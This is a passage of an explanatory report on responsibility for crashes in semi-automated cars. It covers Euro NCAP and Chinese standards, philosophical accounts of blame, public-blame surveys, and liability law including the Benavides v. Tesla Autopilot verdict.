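Euro NCAP counts only the lower of a car's assistance and engagement scores, so a car that scores 90 for assistance and 40 for engagement gets 40. This rule penalises cars that provide a lot of assistance but do little to keep the driver engaged. Euro NCAP then adds up to 100 points for how the car copes with emergencies, and a total of 160 earns the top grade, "very good".

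Driver monitoring carries less weight than this suggests. It accounts for 25 of the 100 engagement points, as much as the system's name, advertising and manuals together. A car with no points for monitoring could still score 75 for engagement and, with a strong result for emergencies, reach the top grade. But it would lose its driver-monitoring points in the main star rating. Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings* reports that these rose from two to 25 in 2026. Drivers tend to be less attentive while assistance is on, yet in some conditions the protocol then lets a car wait 4.5 seconds instead of three before warning a distracted driver. It also awards extra points for a lockout after about three distractions in half an hour.

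Euro NCAP graded four of nine cars "very good" in a 2025 round, before this protocol applied, including the Kia EV3 and Renault 5, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The Tesla Model S, Volvo EX30 and MG ZS were graded "moderate". The Tesla scored 30% for assistance competence, according to Carscoops. The Volvo's system stayed on after repeated warnings to a driver whose hands were off the wheel, according to Carz's *Euro NCAP reveals 2025s best and worst assisted driving systems* (2025). These grades assess how makers designed the safeguards and don't measure how often the cars crash.

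### China's mandatory standard

China is going further than consumer ratings with GB 47955—2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 2 systems. The standard takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers the design of controls and displays, user manuals and training, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. The April draft required cars to check continuously whether the driver's hands were off the wheel or eyes off the road, and to escalate from prompts to an immediate takeover warning, according to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*. The draft gave newly approved models 13 months from the effective date to comply and existing models 25. If the final text keeps those periods, the rules will not apply to every new car until February 2029. A separate standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect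 on 1 July 2027, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026).

The training requirement is unusual, and its value will depend on what manufacturers teach. If they only list the situations their systems cannot handle, the simulator experiment suggests that drivers will supervise no better than before.

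## Who is to blame when a driver felt safe

Training can teach a driver that supervising the car is her job. If she then crashes while sure that the car was handling the situation, how much blame she deserves still depends on what she could have done, what she had reason to believe, what the maker had led her to expect, and what people mean by "responsible".

### Four meanings of "responsible"

A person may be responsible for a crash in any of these senses:

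- She caused it, meaning that it would not have happened without something she did or failed to do.
- She had a duty to prevent it.
- She deserves blame for it, meaning that other people would be right to condemn her conduct.
- She owes compensation for it.

Causing a crash, failing in a duty, being to blame and having to pay often do not go together. The Philadelphia crash would not have happened if the Prius had not broken down, but a driver whose car breaks down has not usually neglected any duty. A driver who has an unforeseeable heart attack at the wheel fails in her duty to steer, yet nobody would blame her. An insurer pays for crashes it did nothing to cause. Payment can also be out of proportion to fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a US rule under which a victim who has lost $100,000 may collect $99,000 from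 a defendant with only 1% of the fault.

Psychologists have tried to explain how people move from deciding who caused a harm to deciding who is to blame. Nguyen and colleagues use Bertram Malle's Path Model of Blame, in which blame for an unintended harm depends on whether a person caused it and was obliged and able to prevent it. In Kelly Shaver's older "causality staircase" (1985), blame rises through four steps, from being merely associated with a harm to causing it, being able to foresee it and intending it. Pöllänen, Read and colleagues apply the staircase to semi-autonomous cars in *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (2020). They put the driver, the car, the manufacturer and the government all on the foreseeability step, which helps explain why people find it hard to choose between them.

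### The argument from control and knowledge

The case for excusing a driver who felt safe runs as follows:

1. A person deserves full blame for a harm only if she had enough control to prevent it and knew, or should have known, that her conduct risked it.
2. A handover that comes too late leaves the driver without that control.
3. A driver whose confidence in the car was reasonable but mistaken did not know of the danger, and it is not true that she should have known.
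4. So a driver who had good reason to feel safe, and got control back too late, does not deserve full blame.

The conclusion is modest, since it leaves room for partial blame. The argument also includes more than it needs, because if full blame requires both control and knowledge, losing either one is enough to reduce the blame.

Most people would accept that blame requires some control, but they may disagree about what counts as control. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) define the relevant ability as having the competence, the skill and the opportunity to act, including enough time, so a working brake pedal is not sufficient. They also draw on the view that nobody's responsibility should exceed their ability. One difficulty for this view is that people blame one another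 for forgetting things, although nobody can decide at a given moment to remember what has slipped their mind. If such blame is fair, control in the final seconds before a crash cannot be all that matters.

A handover in the last second before impact, as in many of the emergency-vehicle crashes that NHTSA studied, gives the driver no useful control. With five or ten seconds, the driver loses only some control, and the takeover experiments show that the amount varies from person to person. But many Level 2 crashes involve no late handover. The San Antonio driver could have braked at any time after the Honda came into view, so the argument that late handovers remove control does little to excuse him.

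The claim about knowledge conflates the belief that a car seldom fails with the belief that its driver can stop watching it. A long clean record justifies only the first. Most of the Tesla drivers whom Nordhoff and Hagenzieker interviewed knew this. A driver can know it and still feel perfectly safe while looking at her phone, but she learns nothing new about the car from that feeling.

Ignorance sometimes excuses a driver. The San Antonio driver can hardly be blamed for not knowing a limit of his cruise control that the owner's manual left out, but that does not excuse looking away. The premise about knowledge applies much better to a Level 3 driver, whose car is officially approved to drive while she looks elsewhere.

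### Whether the driver chose the risk

The most serious objection is that the driver had control earlier and knew the risk, but gave up that control and ignored what she knew. Nobody excuses a drunk driver for being too drunk to brake, because she chose to drink and then drive. Someone who writes an e-mail while driving with Level 2 automation has likewise chosen to be unable to react. If she has also ignored warnings, she cannot say that the risk never occurred to her. Tesla, for example, bluntly told early users of Full Self-Driving Beta that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025, *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*).

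The objection holds for deliberate distraction, but drivers also lose track of the road without choosing to. Some drivers on Victor's test track crashed while looking straight at the object ahead, and their only relevant choice was to use the system as instructed. A commuter whose mind wanders chose to switch the system on, but its maker sold it to her to be used.

Drivers who did choose to look away can also argue that the product encouraged them. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, argues that carmakers worked to win the public's trust in automation and should share responsibility when that trust proves misplaced. Tesla told viewers in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and it later emerged that the company had staged the footage, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

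At the trial over a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash in Florida, the engineering professor Missy Cummings testified that drivers could not easily get at the owner's manual, which contained critical warnings. Tesla also knew that drivers were ignoring the car's alerts, and it had not blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025). Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025) reports that the jurors agreed Tesla had done too little to prevent misuse. They still found the driver, who had been looking for a dropped phone, 67% responsible, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

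Other Americans also seem open to the reply. In *What would I see in court?*, Stewart and Gallegos (2025) gave 403 US respondents four stories in which a self-driving car misread a road sign and the driver did not notice. They then asked respondents how their views would change if the maker's commercials had said drivers could multitask and ignore the road. In three of the four stories, more than half blamed the maker more.

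A driver can deserve full blame even if someone else is to blame for encouraging her. Courts divide fault into percentages that add up to 100, but moral blame has no fixed total. If a passenger urges a driver to race, the passenger deserves some blame, and the driver may deserve as much as if she had thought of it herself. Encouragement reduces her blame only if it deceives her or makes it unreasonably difficult to do the right thing. An advertisement deceives her if it says she need not watch the road. A system that requires her to stay alert for an hour with nothing to do comes close to making the right thing unreasonably difficult. Neither reason applies to a driver who understood the warning, had no trouble staying alert and stopped watching because she wanted to answer a message.

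### What changes at Level 3

At Level 2, a driver who looks away from the road for more than a moment violates her duty. If she does it deliberately, she therefore deserves some blame, however safe she felt. At Level 3 she may look away, and she is no more at fault for reading e-mail than a passenger would be. The objection about earlier choices is much weaker here, because the system was designed and approved to allow that choice.

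The driver is still the fallback, so if she sleeps through a takeover request, she deserves blame for having gone to sleep. But if the car fails without issuing a request while she is reading, she has not neglected any duty. The harder case is a driver who responds at once but needs 12 seconds to take control because she was absorbed in a document. She has done what her role requires, and the maker should have planned for her slowness.

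JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) raises the possibility that a car could already have put its driver in an unrecoverable position by the time it signals her to take over. In that case, neither ten seconds of warning nor any other amount would give her real control, however promptly she responded.

Ju and Kim (2024) point out in *Willingness to take responsibility* that if a driver is not fully responsible until the countdown ends, she may hesitate to take over before then. They ran a video survey and a text survey, each with 250 people, about an emergency in which the car would sacrifice either the driver or a group of pedestrians unless the participant intervened. When the driver would die, 88.2% chose to take over, but only 59.4% did so when the pedestrians would. The gap may reflect self-preservation more than fear of blame, since taking over to save the pedestrians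 could endanger the driver. Still, a rule that blamed only the person holding the wheel would reward waiting. It makes more sense to start the duty to respond at the takeover request and to base blame for the outcome on what the driver could achieve after it.

### Two equally confident drivers

Suppose two commuters have each driven 5,000 miles with a Level 2 system without seeing it fail, and are equally confident in it. One system fails once every 100,000 miles and the other once every 10,000, but neither driver could tell this from what they have seen. On the same morning, both look down at a phone for three seconds. The less reliable car drifts and injures a motorcyclist, while the other stays in its lane.

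Only one of the drivers has caused an injury that calls for compensation. But both had the same evidence and did the same thing, so it is hard to see why one behaved worse. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. Some accept that luck can affect how much blame a person deserves. If it cannot, the two drivers are equally blameworthy, whether or not their confidence was accurate.

A driver who feels much safer than she is may or may not be at fault, depending on what she had reason to believe and what she had a duty to do. If the injured motorcyclist's lawyer showed that the driver's sense of safety was badly wrong, that alone would neither prove her careless nor excuse her. If both commuters had been using Level 3 systems, neither would have been wrong to look down. If the less reliable car had made several visible mistakes that month, its driver would have had reason to doubt it,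 and the same confidence would have been unreasonable.

The accuracy of drivers' confidence matters more in judging the makers. A company with records from thousands of cars can know that its system fails once every 10,000 miles, while no single owner can. If it lets those owners feel as safe as they would in a car ten times as reliable, it does so despite having the knowledge and the means to correct them.

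### A car that halves crashes

Suppose 100,000 people who drive manually have 1,000 crashes a year. They switch to a new Level 3 system and have only 500 a year, but every crash happens just after a takeover request that no ordinary driver could have handled in time.

Withholding the system would mean 500 more crashes a year, so the maker does not deserve blame merely because people crash in it. It may deserve blame for any of the 500 crashes that still happen if it could have prevented them at reasonable cost, for example by warning drivers earlier. The drivers deserve hardly any blame, although many of the crashes would have been their fault under manual driving. If people kept blaming whoever was at the wheel, they would blame fewer drivers than before, but with much less justification, and the maker would have less reason to improve its handovers.

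The benefit may also be uneven. The average driver's risk of a crash has fallen from 1% to 0.5% a year, but a careful driver's risk might have been only 0.3% before. If nobody can handle these handovers, her risk is now 0.5% too, and she cannot lower it by driving well. She has a reasonable complaint even though the system has halved the average risk. That complaint supports paying people who are hurt in such crashes without first having to find someone who behaved badly.

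### The responsibility gap and its critics

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for a harm for which nobody seems to meet the conditions for blame. He was concerned with machines that learn, because their makers cannot fully predict what they will do and their users cannot control it, so it seems unfair to blame either. In the imagined Level 3 system, 500 people a year crash, but the drivers lack control and the maker was right to sell the system.

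The theory fits carmakers less well than it fits the machines Matthias described. A carmaker may be unable to predict which mistake a neural network will make on a particular bend, but it can measure how often mistakes happen, restrict the roads on which the system works and monitor how customers use it. A company that knows it will cause some injuries has a duty to reduce them, even if it doesn't know which ones will occur. Carmakers can also foresee some specific failures. Ford, for example, chose to have BlueCruise's cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at high speed.

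Some philosophers think that there is no responsibility gap. Maximilian Kiener argued in 2025 that AI produces "responsibility abundance", meaning that there are too many candidates for responsibility. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, describe this as the difficulty of attributing responsibility clearly when several moral agents are possible. After a Level 3 crash, the candidates might include the driver, the engineers, the managers who approved the release and the regulator who allowed it. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, also notes recent replies arguing that such cases are less intractable than they first appear. Sceptics can add that some harms are nobody's fault. If a boulder falls on a well-maintained road, people do not usually call that a responsibility gap.

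Even when many parties could be blamed, none may deserve much blame, because each may have an excuse. For example, the driver was allowed to read, the engineers met the standard, and the regulator relied on the best evidence there was. Nobody would then be to blame, and the crash would be much like the fall of the boulder, except that somebody profited from the product. The critics seem right that most crashes in semi-automated cars leave no responsibility gap, because at Level 2 there is usually a driver who looked away, a maker that could have made that harder, or both. A true gap is most likely at Level 3, when everyone has acted reasonably and somebody is hurt anyway.

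### Moral crumple zones

Somebody usually gets the blame, often the person closest to the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people may misattribute responsibility to a human who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

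One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the indirect one they relied on was misleading. Newspapers reported the accident as human error. Another example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to regain control. News reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on that model.

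Elish also describes certification rules under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control, even though research shows that people handle such handovers badly. If a crash follows, only the pilot is left to blame. The ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157 could have the same effect. A car that waits ten seconds has met the requirement, so a driver who was not ready may look like the only one at fault.

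The clearest road example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber's software misidentified the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was disabled while the software was driving. The safety driver had been looking down. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts that prosecutors later charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

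Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone can mislead if people treat every blamed operator as a scapegoat. Uber employed the safety driver to watch the road, and she was not watching it. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. An operator is a crumple zone only if she gets more blame than she deserves, and deciding that requires a separate judgement about what she controlled and knew. The San Antonio driver fits only in part, because his distraction and the car's failure to detect the Honda both contributed to the crash.

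Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public, and partly because the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. A Level 3 driver whose system fails without warning is in a similar position, at least if her car has recorded what happened.

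### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have also asked how to design systems so that responsibility is clear before anything goes wrong. The idea of meaningful human control began in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a theory with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved, such as a driver's wish to give cyclists room. The tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one human who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

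Neither condition requires anyone to have their hands on the wheel. A car that steers itself can be under meaningful human control, and holding the wheel does not guarantee such control. BlueCruise shows how hard the conditions are to apply. When it did not respond to the stationary Honda, it tracked the engineers' wish to avoid false alarms but not the driver's wish to stay alive. Ford's engineers understood this limit, which bears on the tracing condition, but Ford relied for supervision on a driver who may not have understood it. Because the tracing condition requires the person to understand the system, a maker cannot satisfy it simply by getting the driver to accept responsibility on a screen. Without that requirement, the theory would make the driver a moral crumple zone.

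Tracking bears directly on perceived safety, because a driver can judge for herself whether the car is doing what she wants. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, tested this connection using interviews with 99 Tesla drivers. A program searched the transcripts for mentions of a manoeuvre, such as braking, within 20 words of a term such as "safe" or "trust". The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. The table adds up their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

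| What the driver expressed | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the system | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

All 37 mentions of feeling unsafe came from situations in which the car had not done what the driver wanted. But drivers felt safe in 13 of the 50 such situations that had a safety rating. Seven of these 13 involved braking, four changing lanes and two accelerating. Some drivers felt safe when the car braked wrongly because they could step in quickly, and one almost always kept a foot on the accelerator for that purpose. Another was impressed when the car moved into a lane that turned out to be faster, although it had not looked it.

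These two attitudes have different implications for blame. The driver with a foot on the pedal felt safe because she was vigilant, as Level 2 requires. A driver who assumes that the car knows better no longer takes it as a warning when the car does something she doesn't want, so she might wait in the same way while it steered towards a barrier.

The link between tracking and feeling safe is probably weaker than the counts suggest. The researchers had only the drivers' own words, and a frightened driver is likely to say the car did the wrong thing. They also counted remarks rather than drivers. And a driver can report only the failures she noticed. The car may track her wishes perfectly for months before a silent failure, so her confidence is understandable, but she can infer little from those months about how the car will handle the next obstacle.

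In their later study, Suryana and colleagues applied both conditions to 103 interviews. How clearly responsibility could be traced depended on how consistently drivers followed the safety rules, how confident they were and which Tesla system they used. In the simulator study by George and colleagues, drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the automation steered against each other. A car that resists its driver's corrections may therefore weaken her control when she needs it, while leaving her formally responsible.

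### Whom the public blames

Surveys can show whom voters and jurors are likely to blame, though not who deserves it. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) described cars with a main driver and a standby driver meant to correct the main driver's errors. Either could be a human or a machine. A pedestrian died in every story, and participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and, in most of the studies, for causing the death.

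Participants mostly blamed the standby driver, whether human or machine, when only that driver made a mistake, by steering a car on a safe course into a pedestrian. But when the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to intervene, both had made a mistake, and participants in all five studies blamed the human more than the machine.

| Study | Participants | Material | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
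|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas with one or five pedestrians | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic news articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic news articles | 2.6 |

People also blamed the machine less when it shared the driving with a human. In the first study, a machine acting as main driver received 68 points when the standby driver was another machine, but 57 when it was a person. Awad and Levine conclude that juries may be too lenient towards carmakers and that regulators may need to set safety standards instead. The fifth study, which had the best sample, gives this conclusion only modest support because the difference there was less than three points.

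The five studies compared a human and a machine that had made the same mistake. They did not cover cases where the human could hardly have avoided the mistake, which matter most for the argument about control. Beckers and colleagues gave 250 people one of five stories about a partly automated car that had driven well for a long time. The car then met a situation it could not handle and signalled the driver to take over immediately, but she failed to do so and crashed. Depending on the story, she had been attentive, briefly distracted or distracted for longer. In some of the distraction stories she had chosen to use the car's screen, and in the others her mind had wandered.

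Participants recognised that distraction made the driver less aware of the road, by about 31 points out of 100, and that less awareness made her less able to take over. But her ability to take over had no significant effect on how responsible they held her. They gave her about 65 points more responsibility than the car and 56 more than the manufacturer. Whether she had chosen the distraction made no significant difference, though it should have made a large one according to the argument from control and knowledge.

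Each participant read only one story, and people might distinguish between a driver who could respond and one who could not if they saw both. Participants also rated responsibility in general, so some may have meant that the driver had a duty to take over, not that she deserved condemnation. Even so, there was no sign that blame moved to the manufacturer as the driver's chances of responding got worse.

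Pöllänen and colleagues described a car closer to Level 3. They told some of their 396 Australian participants that a semi-autonomous car controls all aspects of driving and that its driver must take over when prompted. In the story, the car hit a pedestrian, but there was no mention of a prompt, so the driver had arguably neglected no duty. Participants still blamed her significantly more than the user of a fully autonomous car with no steering wheel. They also blamed the manufacturer more than they did when the car was manually driven, and they blamed it most when the car was fully autonomous.

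Part of the explanation may be that people blame a human more if she could in theory have taken control, as Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*. In one of their experiments, 454 Americans read about a fully autonomous car that injured a child, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *The Illusion of Control*. If the car had an override, participants more readily saw the human as a cause and imagined what she might have done differently. People may even blame occupants who have no control. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Zhai and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which participants did so partly because they expected the occupants to foresee the harm.

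Studies disagree about whether drivers get most of the blame. In one led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University, people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver of a semi-autonomous car (Society for Risk Analysis, *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, 2021). Nguyen and colleagues cite another, by Franklin and others, that found greater blame for automated drivers. Differences between the stories used in the studies could explain some of the disagreement. Awad and Levine's participants also blamed the machine heavily when it alone had made the mistake, so who gets blamed probably depends on whether the driver seems to have failed too.

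Newer experiments outside driving suggest why people blame the human. In four studies with about 1,800 people, Nyilasy and colleagues described a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or another person, and a harmful error that could have come from either partner. Participants held the employee more responsible when the other partner was an AI, by 7 to 14 points out of 100, even when they had to imagine being the employee. The best-fitting explanation was that they saw the AI as having less autonomy. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked people to oversee decisions while a support system limited them to six, four, two or one of the possible options. Participants with fewer options did not hold the system's developer more responsible.

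When people do blame a machine, that blame may not pass to the company behind it. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 US participants stories about harm from generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, and asked them to divide the fault. About 36% assigned some of it to the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked participants to divide it again among the company, the user and the victim. Where someone had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the method of calculation. None of the stories involved a car, but a juror who starts by blaming "the Autopilot" would face the same choice.

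## How the law divides liability between driver and maker

A court can order only people and companies to pay damages, although a juror may blame "the Autopilot". Courts judge drivers and makers under separate rules. The driver's sense of safety matters under both, because overconfidence can make her negligent and can also help to show that her car was defective.

### Where perceived safety enters the law

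A driver is negligent if she takes less care than a reasonable driver would in the same situation, even if she felt safe. At Level 2 a reasonable driver watches the road, so overconfidence does not excuse a long look at a phone. At Level 3 a reasonable driver may look away, so the dispute shifts to how the driver responded to the takeover request.

A maker can be liable for a defective product even if nobody at the company was careless. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out two tests for a defective design under Florida law, which governed the best-known Autopilot case. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when the product is used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility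 test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

Under the consumer expectations test, drivers' beliefs about a car become evidence against its maker. The injured person has to prove that the car failed to do something ordinary drivers expect, such as brake for a parked vehicle. Foreseeable misuse works in a similar way. After years of research on complacency, a maker can hardly claim to be surprised that drivers of a reliable Level 2 car look away.

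Makers must also warn of dangers that are neither obvious nor already known to the user. Rules on advertising apply even if nobody has crashed.

| Legal question | Whose beliefs matter | Effect of overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was the driver negligent? | A reasonable driver's | Counts against the driver if a careful person would not have acted on it |
| Was the design defective? | Ordinary consumers' | Counts against the maker if it is widespread |
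| Was the misuse foreseeable? | The maker's | Counts against the maker if it knew, or should have known, how people would behave |
| Did the maker have to warn? | A reasonable person's and the driver's own | Counts against the maker if the driver did not know the danger |
| Was the marketing misleading? | Buyers' | Counts against the maker, with or without a crash |

Suppose a driver reads a message because she believes her Level 2 car will stop for any parked lorry. Her mistake counts only against her if hardly anyone else believes this, but it also counts against the maker if an advertisement has led half the owners to believe it. A court can hold both liable without contradiction, because the driver should have watched the road and the maker should have expected that many drivers would not.

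### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was on. It limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing about 62. He dropped his phone and bent down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

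According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It neither braked nor sounded a warning. Autopilot aborted about 1.65 seconds before impact, giving only a visual alert. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away, a distance that takes about 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph.

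McGee's evidence about his own beliefs supported both a finding that he was negligent and the claim against Tesla. He knew that the car was not self-driving and that reacting to stop signs was his job, but he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to avoid crashes. Judge Beth Bloom wrote that a juror could see him as the captain of a ship, who answers for the voyage but expects the first mate to step in.

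The record of warnings also counted against both McGee and Tesla. In three months of owning the car, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he was inattentive. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On his last drive he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings. He had plainly ignored the warnings, but Tesla had recorded this behaviour and had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

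Tesla asked Bloom to dismiss the case before trial, arguing that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that reasonable people might not find that danger obvious given the system's name and what Tesla had said about it. Messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so she classed them as instructions, not warnings. The owner's manual did mention both. McGee had not read it, which would normally defeat a claim about its warnings, but Bloom left the jury to decide whether Tesla had made the manual too hard to find.

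The judge did dismiss the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented the car. Florida law requires the injured people themselves to have relied on the false statement, and Benavides and Angulo had been standing by the road.

The plaintiffs' case was weakest on causation. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. But the plaintiffs had to show only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause of the crash. One expert argued that McGee would probably have been more attentive if the car had refused to engage Autopilot on that road.

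### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the suffering of Benavides's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's 33% of that comes to the $19.5 million that Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives for the estate. The $23.1 million for Angulo implies a full award of $70 million, so Tesla's share of the compensation was

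0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) ≈ $42.6 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's bill to about $243 million. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum, according to Marquette University Law School. The school also describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, which Tesla won. The plaintiff in that case was the driver, who had been drinking. Jurors may find it easier to hold a maker liable to a bystander, who never chose to use the system.

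Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Stempel (2026) reports that Tesla had argued carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The company appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the case was still pending there in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, is supporting Tesla, as are three other groups. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the Model S met the industry standards of 2019, the year Florida law uses to judge the car. The plaintiffs said the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber replies that ordinary buyers expected none of these features in 2019, and that the braking feature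 might have made cars brake for hazards that did not exist.

The plaintiffs had an answer on the first feature, since Cadillac's Super Cruise already did not operate on unsuitable roads. The larger disagreement is about how to describe what consumers expected. Few people in 2019 expected a camera to track their eyes, but many may have expected a car to brake for an SUV it had detected. The consumer-expectations test concerns how safely the product performs, which favours the second description. But there was little evidence of what drivers believed. A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers (7%) wrongly thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself, but this does not show how many expected it to brake.

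The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. WLF (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that Florida law does not allow punitive damages against a company that followed industry standards and worked to reduce the risks. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the award only if the court counts Tesla's share of the compensation alone, which would set the limit at about $128 million. Three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, far above what the jury awarded.

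### Misleading names and advertising

Regulators can act on a misleading name without proving that it caused a crash. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Tesla had broken state law by marketing its cars with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, the agency permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension by addressing its use of the term "Autopilot".

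The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and had kept its licences. Tesla had already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. Neither change compensated people who had bought cars under the old names.

Buyers have found it harder to win compensation as a group. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California sue together over the company's self-driving claims (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The judges found no proof that every customer in the group had seen the same statement on Tesla's website (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The drivers have since asked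 the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

The legal test for misleading marketing depends on who brings the claim. A regulator needs to show only that the wording misleads. Buyers who sue together may need to show that all of them saw it. Bystanders in Florida cannot sue for misrepresentation unless they relied on the marketing, but they can still use it as evidence of what ordinary drivers expected, as they did in *Benavides*.

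### Which rules are in force

The United States has no national rule on who is liable when a Level 3 system hands over control, while Germany has had one since 2017. Elsewhere, several of the most important rules do not yet apply.

| Rules | Status on 5 December 2026 | What they change |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Road Traffic Act, sections 1a and 1b | In force since June 2017 | Let a Level 3 driver look away, but require her to take over promptly |
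| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed in May 2024; the government plans to complete its introduction in the second half of 2027 | Protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself |
| EU, Product Liability Directive of 2024 | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Makes it easier to prove that software or a car was defective |
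| China, Supreme People's Court opinion on AI disputes | Issued in 2026; guides courts now | Sets out when drivers, makers or both must pay |
| China, revised Road Traffic Safety Law | Draft; first reading in August 2026 | Would regulate automated cars in national law for the first time |

### Germany's Road Traffic Act

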